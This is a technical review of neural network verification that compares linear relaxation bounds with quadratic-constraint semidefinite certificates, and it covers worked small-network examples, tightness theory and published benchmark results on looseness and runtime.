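# Quadratic-constraint certificates and linear relaxations for neural networks: measured conservatism and scalability

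## What do the two kinds of certificate compute, and how is their looseness measured?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably for every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because a network that passes on a million inputs may fail on the next one. A perturbation too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier assign a wrong label, and sensor noise can degrade a learned controller. Researchers therefore look for a certificate, a computed proof that the network's output satisfies a stated limit for every input in the set.

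Exact certificates exist, but the problem is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a widely used kind of artificial neuron. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early exact solver, can need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of a single input to a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Most methods give up exactness and replace each neuron with a looser description, which permits everything the real neuron does and some things it never does. They then compute the worst case under that description. The resulting limit is always valid but usually too pessimistic, and its distance from the true worst case is the method's conservatism, or looseness.

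The two families of methods describe each neuron differently. Linear relaxations, developed mainly in machine learning, use straight lines. Quadratic-constraint certificates use quadratic inequalities and come from robust control, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system stable when parts of it are uncertain.

### The verification problem

A ReLU returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. With z for the neuron's input and y for its output, y = max(0, z). A feedforward network alternates weighted sums with layers of ReLUs. Starting from the network's input y₀ = x, each layer k computes

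z_k = W_k y_{k−1} + b_k, y_k = max(0, z_k),

and a last weighted sum of the final layer gives the output f(x). The weights W and biases b are fixed numbers left over from training.

The verification problem is to find the largest value of c·f(x), a chosen linear function of the output, as x ranges over an input set. In the literature, this set is often a box or a Euclidean ball. A box contains every x whose coordinates are each within ε of a centre point x̂, so all coordinates can change by ε at once. A Euclidean ball contains every x within straight-line distance ρ of x̂, so a large change in one coordinate leaves less room for the others to change.

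For a classifier, which outputs one score per class, c can be chosen to give the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right class. If the maximum of that difference is below zero, the network doesn't choose that wrong class for any input in the set. A proof of robustness repeats the calculation for each wrong class. For a controller, each c can be the outward normal of one face of a region that the output must not leave.

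A method that relaxes the neurons returns a number d such that c·f(x) ≤ d for every x in the set. If d is low enough, the property holds. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe or the bound may be loose.

### Straight lines

The linear methods need to know, for each neuron, an interval [l, u] that contains its input z for every x in the set. If l is at least zero, the neuron always passes its input through, and if u is at most zero it always returns zero. In both cases a single straight line describes it exactly. The difficulty lies with unstable neurons, whose interval straddles zero, so that the bend in the ReLU falls inside it. The triangle relaxation replaces the bent graph with three inequalities:

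y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third constraint keeps y on or below the chord joining the graph's endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). For a neuron with input in [−1, 1], the chord gives y ≤ (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to ½. The triangle's area is u|l|/2, so the slack grows quickly as the interval widens. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that no convex relaxation relating a single ReLU's z to its y can be tighter.

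The LP relaxation applies the triangle to every unstable neuron and keeps the weighted sums as equations. A linear programming solver then finds the input x and neuron values that maximize c·f(x) under these constraints. The method treats the neurons jointly in the sense that their values must all be consistent with the same x.

When the input set is a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact intervals [l, u] for the first layer. The input of neuron j ranges over its value at x̂, plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights feeding it. Deeper layers accumulate error because interval arithmetic ignores that two neurons may be unable to reach their extremes together. Solving two linear programs per neuron, one for each end of its interval, gives tighter intervals, but Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may have millions of neurons and hence millions of subproblems.

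Linear bound propagation does without a general solver. Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CROWN. It gives each unstable neuron a single upper line, the chord, and a single lower line y ≥ az with a slope a between 0 and 1. The procedure starts at the output, where c·f(x) is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. It swaps each y with a positive coefficient for that neuron's upper line and each y with a negative coefficient for its lower line. What remains is a linear function of the last layer's inputs z, and therefore of the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the substitution back to the first layer yields

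c·f(x) ≤ g·x + h for every x in the set,

with g and h now known. The maximum of the right-hand side has a closed form. Over a box it is g·x̂ + h plus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, and over a ball it is g·x̂ + h plus ρ times the Euclidean length of g. The same procedure supplies the intervals [l, u], by treating each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output.

A toy network shows how much the slope a can matter. Let f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) with x in [−1, 1], which equals x and so has maximum 1. The chord bounds the first ReLU above by (x + 1)/2. The lower line bounds the second ReLU below by −ax, so subtracting that ReLU contributes at most ax. Together these give f(x) ≤ ½ + (½ + a)x, which peaks at 1 + a. CROWN sets a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here that gives a = 1 and a bound of 2, twice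 the true maximum, while a = 0 would make the bound exact. CROWN's rule uses only the neuron's own input bounds, but the best slope also depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output.

α-CROWN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient steps on a graphics processor. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any moment without spoiling the proof. The slopes also connect the method to the LP relaxation. With the same intervals [l, u], the best slopes reach exactly the LP optimum, a result that Xu and colleagues credit to the earlier analysis by Salman and colleagues. They then go a step further and optimise the slopes that produce the intervals themselves. A linear program takes those intervals as given, so α-CROWN can come out tighter than the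 LP relaxation as well as faster.

As long as the intervals stay fixed and each ReLU has its own separate convex relaxation, no amount of optimisation gives a tighter bound than the LP with the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Linear methods can get past it with richer relaxations. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still handles one neuron at a time, but relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU together instead of the ReLU alone.

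### Quadratic inequalities

A quadratic constraint is a quadratic inequality that a neuron's input and output always satisfy. For the ReLU, three inequalities suffice:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(z − y) ≥ 0.

If y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, then y(z − y) ≤ 0, so the third inequality holds only when the product is zero, which means that y is either 0 or z. Since y is also at least as large as both, it is the larger of the two, which is the definition of the ReLU. This description is therefore exact and needs no interval [l, u]. The triangle loses information when it describes the neuron, while the quadratic method loses it later, when it combines the constraints.

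The combining step is the S-procedure, which control theorists have long used. To prove that one quadratic expression is nonnegative whenever several others are, it writes the expression as a weighted sum of the others plus a term that is never negative. The weights, called multipliers, must be nonnegative. The smallest possible case fits on one line. Take a single ReLU with input x in [−1, 1] and output y, and suppose the claim is y ≤ 1. Then

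1 − y = ½(1 − x²) + y(x − y) + ½(1 − y)² + ½(x − y)².

Expanding the right-hand side confirms the identity. The factor 1 − x² is nonnegative because x lies in the box, y(x − y) is nonnegative because y is the output of a ReLU, and the last two terms are squares. So 1 − y is nonnegative, which proves the claim. The multipliers were ½ and 1.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, turned this kind of argument into a program named DeepSDP. It stacks the network's input, all neuron outputs and the number 1 into one long vector v. Any quadratic expression in those quantities equals vᵀMv for some symmetric matrix M, so the search for a proof becomes a search for multipliers that satisfy

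M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where the symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

M_in encodes the input set. For a box, it has one constraint per coordinate, (x_i − lower bound)(upper bound − x_i) ≥ 0, each with its own multiplier. For a Euclidean ball, the single constraint ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖² ≥ 0, with one multiplier, is enough.

M_mid holds the network. The weights and biases enter here, together with the multipliers on each neuron's constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues write the product constraint as an equality, whose multiplier may take either sign. They can also add a constraint for any pair of neurons. A line through any two points of the ReLU's graph has a slope between 0 and 1, so two neurons i and j always satisfy

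(y_i − y_j)((z_i − z_j) − (y_i − y_j)) ≥ 0.

This ties neurons together even when they sit in different layers.

M_out holds the claim. It encodes c·f(x) − d, and it is the only place where c and d appear.

The proof that a solution certifies the claim is short. Take any x in the input set, run the network, and fill in v with the actual values. Then vᵀM_in v and vᵀM_mid v are both nonnegative, because every constraint inside them holds and every multiplier has an allowed sign. The three terms add up to at most zero. So vᵀM_out v is at most zero, which is the statement c·f(x) ≤ d. In the one-neuron example, with v = (x, y, 1), the three matrices add up to

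| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| y | ½ | −1 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | −½ |

and its eigenvalues are 0, −½ and −3/2.

The multipliers and d enter the sum linearly, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimising d subject to that condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem for which general solvers exist. If the solver finds no suitable multipliers for a given d, the claim may still be true, because a true inequality need not have a proof of this form. The intervals [l, u] can also enlarge the set of multipliers the solver may use. If a quick preliminary pass shows that a neuron is always active or always inactive, some of its inequalities become equations, whose multipliers may take either sign. The same framework covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, with constraints that bound the function or its slope but don't determine the function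 exactly.

A year before the journal-style account of DeepSDP, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) reached a closely related program by a different route in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. They collect 1, the input and the neuron outputs into a vector v and form the matrix P = vvᵀ of all their pairwise products. Every quadratic constraint on the neurons then becomes a linear constraint on the entries of P. A matrix that comes from an actual run of the network has rank one, and this condition makes the problem hard. They replace it with the weaker requirement that P has no negative eigenvalue, and maximise c·f(x) over the resulting larger set of matrices.

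Given the same constraints, the two formulations are duals. One minimizes an upper limit over the multipliers, and the other maximizes an attainable value over the matrix P. Any multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality prove a valid limit, but a P that satisfies its constraints proves one only if it attains the maximum. The published versions also use somewhat different constraints. Raghunathan and colleagues add no pairwise slope constraints but bound each layer's activations by interval arithmetic. Without these bounds, their certificates left more than 90% of test images unproved.

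### Splitting the problem

Both kinds of certificate give tighter bounds when the input set is smaller. Partitioning, one of two techniques that exploit this, cuts the input set into cells, bounds the output over each cell and combines the results. It works best when the network has few inputs, because the number of cells needed tends to rise steeply with the number of input dimensions.

Branch and bound splits the problem into branches, often by making an unstable ReLU active in one and inactive in the other, and computes a bound for each branch. It discards branches whose bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the rest. With enough time, and if it checks whether each combination of splits is feasible, it can determine exactly whether the property holds.

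### Yardsticks for looseness

The most direct measure of looseness is the gap between the proved limit d and the true maximum, often given as a fraction of that maximum. Mixed-integer linear programming, which encodes each unstable ReLU as an on-off choice, can compute the true maximum only for small networks. In the comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues on random networks, the exact value is available for one and two hidden layers but not for three, four or five.

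Beyond that size, experimenters fall back on the worst output they can find. They may draw random inputs, or run an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises c·f(x) and moves it back whenever it leaves the set. Any input found this way gives a value that the network really attains, so the true maximum is at least that large. It may be larger, since a better search could find a worse input. A sampled optimum is therefore a one-sided reference:

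worst value found ≤ true maximum ≤ d.

If the certified bound d is close to the value the best attack reaches, both the certificate and the attack are good, but if they are far apart, the measurement can't show how much of the gap comes from a loose certificate and how much from a weak attack. Two certificates are still easy to rank, because the one with the lower d is tighter whatever the reference. Percentages are less reliable because they depend on the reference. For example, if one method proves 12, another proves 11, and the best attack reaches 10, the second method seems to close half of the gap. If the true maximum is 10.9, it has closed about nine tenths.

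The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which a method proves that the classification cannot change. Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search, increasing ε when the bound proves the label and decreasing it when the bound does not. A successful attack at some size shows that the true safe radius is smaller, so the true radius lies between the certified radius and the radius at which the attack succeeds. Salman and colleagues found that on their image classifiers, the radius at which PGD succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the linear methods could certify.

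Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method proves robust at a fixed perturbation size. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compute it on the first 200 test images and compare it with an upper limit, the share of images on which the PGD attack fails. Some papers instead report the share of images that do not count toward verified accuracy. On one four-layer network for handwritten digits, the attack of Raghunathan and colleagues fooled the network on 9% of 1,000 images at ε = 0.1, and their semidefinite certificate left 18% unproved, so the true error rate lies between those figures. Under attack, the correct class still led by an average margin of 1.2 on the unproved images and 4.5 on the proved ones. This suggests that a stronger attack might break some of the unproved images and that the certificate is less loose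 than the 9-point gap implies. The choice of perturbation size determines how far apart the methods appear, because almost every method proves almost every image at a tiny size and no method proves any at a huge one.

For a network that controls a physical system, a method computes an outer bound on the reachable set, which contains all states the system can occupy after a given number of steps. The area of this bound, or its volume in more than two dimensions, measures the looseness, usually by comparison with a cloud of simulated trajectories. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes this cloud as an under-approximation of the reachable set, so it is one-sided in the same way as an attack. A dense sample approximates the set closely when there are two state variables, but can miss entire regions when there are many. In control, unlike in classification, the network's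 output at one step affects its input at the next, so looseness compounds over time.

The remaining measure is runtime, which is hard to compare across papers because the hardware differs. Fazlyab and colleagues ran their solver on a five-core personal computer, Zhang and colleagues restricted CROWN to a single processor thread, and Chiu and colleagues used a data-centre graphics card. Times are comparable when one team runs all the methods on one machine. Even then, the intervals [l, u] can bias a comparison, because a linear program that starts from crude intervals gives a looser bound than the triangle relaxation can achieve with better ones. For this reason, Raghunathan and colleagues gave the linear and semidefinite programs the same interval-arithmetic bounds on their four-layer network.

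## When is a quadratic certificate tighter than a linear one, and when is it looser?

Neither kind of certificate is tighter on every problem. Even networks with one or two neurons can show why, and their true maximum is easy to find, so the looseness of each bound is known exactly.

### Inputs in a ball

Let y₁ = max(0, x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₂). The maximum of y₁ + y₂ over the unit disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 is √2 ≈ 1.414, attained at x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2.

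Each input ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation gives yᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2. Adding the two chords gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1 + √2/2 ≈ 1.707,

because x₁ + x₂ is at most √2 on the disc. Better slopes can't lower this figure. The point with both inputs at 1/√2 and both outputs at about 0.854 satisfies every constraint of the relaxation and reaches the bound.

The quadratic certificate is exact. It puts a multiplier of 1/√2 on the disc constraint and √2 on each product constraint yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0, which leaves four squares:

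√2 − y₁ − y₂ = (1/√2)(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + √2[y₁(x₁ − y₁) + y₂(x₂ − y₂)] + (1/√2)[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (y₁ − 1/√2)² + (y₂ − 1/√2)²].

The second-degree terms on the right-hand side cancel, the linear terms sum to −y₁ − y₂, and the constants sum to √2. Every term on the right is nonnegative for any actual run of the network, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ √2.

With n inputs in the unit ball and n ReLUs, the true maximum of the sum is √n. The same certificate proves it, with multipliers √n/2 on the ball and √n on each product constraint:

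√n − Σyᵢ = (√n/2)(1 − Σxᵢ²) + √n Σyᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) + (√n/2) Σ[(xᵢ − yᵢ)² + (yᵢ − 1/√n)²].

The chords give (√n + n)/2. For 100 neurons the linear bound is 55 and the truth is 10.

The linear bound is loose because it relaxes each neuron over its own interval, and the product of those intervals is a box that encloses the ball. Chiu and colleagues point out that the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. In the ball, an input can reach 1 only if all the others are zero, but the chords must hold even where every input is 1. The calculation above uses the ball at the end to limit Σxᵢ, but each chord has already added an offset of ½.

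A joint bound avoids most of that cost. Since yᵢ = (xᵢ + |xᵢ|)/2, and the absolute values |xᵢ| sum to at most √n on the ball,

Σyᵢ ≤ ½Σxᵢ + √n/2.

This is still a linear bound with the same slopes as the chords, but its offset is √n/2 instead of n/2, which for 100 neurons is 5 instead of 50. Chiu and colleagues prove that this offset is the best possible for one ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, and that it improves on the chords' offset by at most a factor of √n. The complete bound improves by less, from 55 to 10 in the 100-neuron example. Their SDP-CROWN method uses such joint offsets in linear bound propagation.

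None of this looseness appears on a box. If each xᵢ ranges freely over [−1, 1], the true maximum of Σyᵢ is n. The chords and the quadratic method both give this bound, the latter by adding up n copies of the one-neuron proof.

### One neuron with an uneven interval

The linear method gives the tighter bound on a smaller problem, maximising max(0, x) − 0.75x over x in [−1, 3]. The objective is convex, so its maximum is at an endpoint, and both endpoints give 0.75. The triangle relaxation bounds y = max(0, x) above by the chord from (−1, 0) to (3, 3), which is y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75, so it proves an upper bound of exactly 0.75.

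For the quadratic method, use the three ReLU constraints and the input constraint (x + 1)(3 − x) ≥ 0. The best bound they can prove is 0.875:

0.875 − (y − 0.75x) = ⅛(x + 1)(3 − x) + ½y(x − y) + ⅛(x − 2y + 2)².

A geometric reading of the semidefinite program shows why no other multipliers do better. Raghunathan and colleagues introduced it, and Richard Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, developed it into a theory. A matrix P with no negative eigenvalue is a table of inner products between vectors. The relaxation therefore replaces the number 1 by a unit vector **e**, and x and y by vectors **x** and **y**, whose components along **e** play the role of the original numbers. The constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 then requires **y** to lie in the ball that has **x** as a diameter. The highest point of that ball in the direction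 **e** has height (x + ‖**x**‖)/2. The input constraint allows ‖**x**‖² to be as large as 2x + 3, so the upper boundary of the relaxation is the curve

y = (x + √(2x + 3))/2.

This curve meets the ReLU's graph at both endpoints and lies above the chord between them. At x = ½ it allows y = 1.25, where the chord allows 1.125, and 1.25 − 0.375 = 0.875.

The solution at that point is a weighted average of two input-output pairs that a ReLU cannot produce, (x, y) = (−1, 0.5) with weight ⅝ and (3, 2.5) with weight ⅜. A ReLU would output 0 and 3 for these inputs. The product constraint still holds for the average because the two values of y(x − y), −0.75 and 1.25, average to zero with these weights. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, trace the looseness of semidefinite relaxations in general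 to this effect. They reformulate verification over a polytope of inputs as an exact convex problem in which every component of the average must be a valid run of the network. That problem is intractable. When they relax it to a semidefinite program, the linear equations between layers still hold for each component, but the inequalities hold only for the weighted average.

On an interval [l, u], the curve is y = (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2. When l = −u, the curve reduces to the chord, which is why the quadratic certificates on [−1, 1] lost nothing. On any other interval, the curve lies strictly above the chord between the endpoints. With a single input, a box and a ball are the same set, so the loss can occur with either.

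In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) plot both relaxations of a single ReLU on the intervals [−4, 1], [−4, 0] and [0, 1]. The semidefinite region is inexact on all three. On [−4, 0], the neuron always outputs zero and the triangle relaxation is exact, but the formula above still allows an output of ½ at x = −1.

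They fix this by adding the chord of every neuron to the semidefinite program as a linear cut, a constraint that removes only false solutions. In the example above, the chord brings the bound back to 0.75. Batten and colleagues prove that with these cuts the semidefinite bound is at least as tight as both the original semidefinite bound and the LP relaxation with the same intervals. Without the cuts, it is not guaranteed to be as tight as the LP relaxation. They show that any solution of the combined program gives a solution of the linear program with the same objective value. They state the result for boxes, but the argument also holds for balls, because a matrix P that satisfies the ball constraint has an average input inside the ball.

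Further cuts can tighten the program. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) add linear cuts step by step in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a procedure that excludes false optima one at a time, and the gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

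### The convex relaxation barrier

The linear bound of 55 in the ball example is an instance of the convex relaxation barrier that Salman and colleagues identified. For given intervals, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a tighter bound than the LP relaxation.

Some verifiers try to improve on the LP relaxation by leaving the neurons unrelaxed. They attach a multiplier to every weighted sum and every neuron equation, then optimise the multipliers. Salman and colleagues prove that this reaches the same bound as the LP. Once the multipliers are fixed, each neuron's subproblem is to minimise a linear function over the points (z, y) of its graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull, which for a ReLU is the triangle. The theorem holds for any convex input set, including boxes and balls, and extends to activation functions such as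 the sigmoid and tanh.

Salman and colleagues list three ways these methods lose precision: they relax a layer over a box, which discards the correlations between its neurons; errors in early layers' intervals widen later ones; and each unstable neuron adds slack. A method that improves on any of these may get past the barrier. Branch and bound addresses the third, and semidefinite relaxations address the first, because the matrix P contains products of different neurons' values.

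This helps on box inputs too. One example has two inputs in the box [−1, 1]² and two neurons with inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the goal is to maximise the sum of their outputs, y₁ + y₂. If both neurons are active the sum is 2x₁, and if only one is active it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, so the true maximum is 2. Each z ranges over [−2, 2], and the chords give y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The LP relaxation attains 3 at x = (1, 0), where both outputs are 1.5. It treats each neuron as a mixture of the two ends of its interval, although neuron 1 can reach an end only when z₂ is zero.

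The quadratic constraints bring the bound down to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The multipliers are ½ + √2/4 on 1 − x₁², √2/4 on 1 − x₂², and √2/2 on each product constraint, and the leftover squares are

½(1 − x₁)² + (√2/2)[(y₁ − z₁/2 − √2/2)² + (y₂ − z₂/2 − √2/2)²].

The quadratic certificate removes more than half of the linear method's excess, but it is not exact. Salman and colleagues conclude that the linear relaxation is sometimes tighter than the semidefinite one, for instance when a layer has a single neuron, and sometimes looser.

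### Constraints between pairs of neurons

So far, each ReLU constraint has involved only one neuron, and the neurons have interacted through the shared input and the requirement that P have no negative eigenvalue. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019), which treats ellipsoids of inputs, points out that a neuron-by-neuron description ignores the fact that all the neurons apply the same function. Including this fact refines the quadratic constraint.

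The slope constraint of Fazlyab and colleagues, which relates the difference between two neurons' outputs to the difference between their inputs, is one way to use the repetition. It doesn't help in the two-neuron box example, because the matrix P that attains 1 + √2 already satisfies it. A different pairwise constraint does help. For every ReLU, y − z is nonnegative, so the product (y₁ − z₁)(y₂ − z₂) must be nonnegative too. In the matrix that attains 1 + √2, this product is about −0.21. With the new constraint, a tighter certificate exists:

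4/3 − ((y₁ + y₂)/2)² = (1 − x₁²) + ⅓(1 − x₂²) + y₁(z₁ − y₁) + y₂(z₂ − y₂) + (y₁ − z₁)(y₂ − z₂) + 3((y₁ − y₂)/2 − ⅔x₂)².

Hence y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4/√3 ≈ 2.309. Coupling has removed about a quarter of the remaining excess over the true value of 2.

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, measured the effect on ACAS Xu, a benchmark set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, over a box of inputs. Their coupling constraints use products of the nonnegative quantities y and y − z for different neurons, including the product in the example. A complete description of repeated ReLUs exists, but applying it to all hidden neurons at once takes too much computation, so they divide the neurons into blocks of at most ten and couple neurons only within a block.

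With constraints on individual neurons alone, the proved interval for the first output had an average width of 182.2. Adding coupling reduced the width to 128.2, and the intervals for the other four outputs narrowed by 28% to 30%. Both runs used the same interval-arithmetic bounds on the neurons, so the comparison isolates the effect of coupling. The average solver time per bound rose from 8.3 to 239 seconds, a large increase for a reduction in width of less than a third. Khalife and colleagues use coupling only for the final output bounds, not when they tighten the bounds on the hidden layers.

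### Exactness for one hidden layer

In the disc example, the semidefinite program returned the exact answer. Richard Zhang asked when this happens. The relaxation is exact if its solution is unique and all the vectors point along **e**, because they then act as ordinary numbers. In matrix terms, this alignment means that P has rank one.

Zhang's theorems concern a modified robustness problem. The usual problem is to find how far an input x̂ must move, in Euclidean distance, before the network prefers a wrong class. Zhang instead asks how far it must move before the network's output comes within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ. The usual problem is the limit of this one as ẑ moves off to infinity and ρ grows with it. Because the distances are Euclidean, the results apply to ball inputs.

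Zhang considers the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the output of a single ReLU within ρ of a target ẑ. The semidefinite relaxation of this problem is exact if and only if ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ/(1 − min{0, x̂/ẑ}). For ẑ = 1, it is therefore loose exactly when x̂ is negative and ρ is at least 1/(1 + |x̂|) but less than 1. If x̂ = −1 and ρ = ¾, the input must move to ¼, a distance of 1.25, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of only √21/4 ≈ 1.146. If ρ = 0.4, the input must move to 0.6, and the lower bound equals the true distance of 1.6.

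For one hidden layer with weight matrix W, either of two conditions is sufficient. The first is trivial, as it requires the original input to meet the target already. The other is

ρ < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖_∞ < ẑ_min² / (2ρκ),

where ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target, ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, and κ is a number that depends only on W and grows when its rows are nearly dependent. Put simply, every neuron's target must be positive, the tolerance ρ must be small, and the starting point must not be too far from the target.

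Zhang's abstract calls these assumptions mild. They are mild for the modified problem but don't cover ordinary classification, where he reports that the relaxation is often loose. The two-neuron box example also has one hidden layer, and its semidefinite bound was 2.414 when the true value was 2. The theorem doesn't apply to that example because the input set is a box and the objective is a linear function of the output. The relaxation can therefore be exact for one hidden layer, but it isn't always.

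The quadratic certificate is usually loose for networks with several hidden layers. Zhang explains this with a network that applies a ReLU twice, max(0, max(0, x)), which computes the same function as one ReLU. With one layer, the condition on the output confines **y** to a ball around the target, and the point of that ball nearest the origin lies on the axis **e**. With two layers, the same condition acts on the first layer's vector through another ReLU, and the ball becomes a hyperboloid, which curves away from the origin more slowly. A vector can then tilt away from **e** without becoming much longer, which lets the program find a false solution.

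The effect appears when maximising max(0, x) − ½x for x in [−1, 1]. The true maximum is ½, and with one ReLU the quadratic constraints give exactly that bound. Inserting the redundant second ReLU raises the bound to √2/2 ≈ 0.707. Constraining the first neuron's output to [0, 1] lowers it to 0.625. Adding the chords restores ½, because the second neuron's chord on [0, 1] is y₂ ≤ y₁. The LP relaxation gives ½ without any added constraints.

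Zhang's experiments on handwritten digits show the same decline with depth. He took the first layers of a convolutional network and solved 1,000 instances of the modified problem for each depth and radius, counting a solution as exact when the largest eigenvalue of P was more than 1,000 times the next largest. He reports that 100% of solutions were exact for a single layer and 0% for two or more layers. A relaxation that fails this test may still give a useful bound. In the box example, the semidefinite bound failed the test but was still much closer to the true value than the linear bound.

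## How do bounds and runtimes compare on a network taken alone?

The examples so far had one or two neurons and a maximum you can work out by hand. Most of the evidence on larger networks comes from two experiments, one from 2019 on random ReLU networks and one from 2026 mainly on tanh networks. Both bound a network's output over a box of inputs, without a controlled system or image labels.

### ReLU networks with random weights

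Fazlyab and colleagues tested DeepSDP on networks with 10 inputs, one output and one to five hidden layers. For each depth, they generated 100 networks with weights and biases drawn from a zero-mean normal distribution. The input box was centred at (1, …, 1) with ε = 0.2. They compared DeepSDP with the exact value from mixed-integer programming, the earlier semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues, and Wong and Kolter's 2017 LP relaxation. The table lists the average upper bounds on the output and DeepSDP's running time.

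| Hidden layers | Exact value | DeepSDP | Earlier SDP | LP relaxation | LP ÷ DeepSDP | DeepSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 1.6 | 0.82 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 3.0 | 8.26 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 4.6 | 34.18 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 7.7 | 78.95 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 | 13.7 | 164.63 s |

DeepSDP's average bound exceeds the exact value by 5% at one layer and 24% at two. The LP relaxation's average bound exceeds it by 69% and 274%, so DeepSDP's excess is less than a tenth as large. Beyond two layers, each additional layer multiplies the LP bound by 7 or 8 and the DeepSDP bound by a little over 4.

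The ratio of 13.7 at five layers shows how fast the LP bound deteriorates, but not whether DeepSDP stays tight. DeepSDP's excess over the true maximum rose from 5% to 24% when the second layer was added. Nobody has computed the true maximum at five layers, so DeepSDP's bound of 218.8 could be many times too high.

The linear bounds are also looser than they would be today. These experiments computed the neurons' intervals with interval arithmetic, whose errors build up with depth. α-CROWN, which appeared in 2020, optimises the intervals along with the slopes and would probably have proved a bound below 3004.9. The networks were untrained, so the ratios may not carry over to trained ones.

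The running times are also hard to interpret because Fazlyab and colleagues don't give the number of neurons per layer for this experiment, and their other tests on random networks with several hidden layers used 10 or 100. The LP relaxation took negligible time at every depth. The exact solver was faster than DeepSDP on one layer, at 0.04 seconds, and slower on two, at 25.96 seconds. The earlier semidefinite program was faster than DeepSDP up to three layers and slower after that.

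In a separate timing test with stated network sizes, DeepSDP took 3.2 seconds on a single-hidden-layer network with 200 neurons, 78.6 seconds with 800 and 3,126.5 seconds with 3,000. The earlier semidefinite program ran out of memory at 1,600 neurons on the same computer, which had 8 gigabytes, while DeepSDP could handle up to 5,000.

Part of DeepSDP's advantage at depth comes from the pairwise slope constraints. On networks with two inputs and 10 neurons per layer, adding them tightened the bounds, especially with many layers. Coupling neurons within the same layer made no difference in these tests, which fits the two-neuron box example. Fazlyab and colleagues describe coupling across layers as "sometimes very effective". They found that most pairs were redundant, but had no method to predict which ones mattered.

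### Does the gap depend on the random weights?

*Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) contains a similar experiment on random ReLU networks with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 10 neurons per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the LP bound was 10.16 and the SDP bound 4.70. With five, they were 37,626 and 629, a ratio of 60, compared with 13.7 in the DeepSDP experiment. The SDP bound is tighter in both experiments, but the size of the gap depends on how the networks are built.

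Partitioning the input set lowered the LP bound by 31% with one hidden layer but by less than 0.001% with five. It lowered the SDP bound by 1% with one layer and by 11% with five. Partitioning roughly doubled the solve time for both methods.

The gap also grows with the number of inputs. In another test from the same study, the ratio of the LP bound to the SDP bound rose from 2.0 with 5 inputs to 2.7 with 10. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for random networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, with high probability the LP bound grows in proportion to md and the SDP bound in proportion to m√d + d√m. If m and d are equal, the ratio grows like √d.

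The LP relaxation is loose for the same reason as in the two-neuron box example. Each neuron reaches the end of its interval for some input, and with weights of fixed size the interval's length is proportional to d. The chords therefore allow all m neurons to be halfway up their chords at once, giving a total proportional to md, although no single input comes close to that total.

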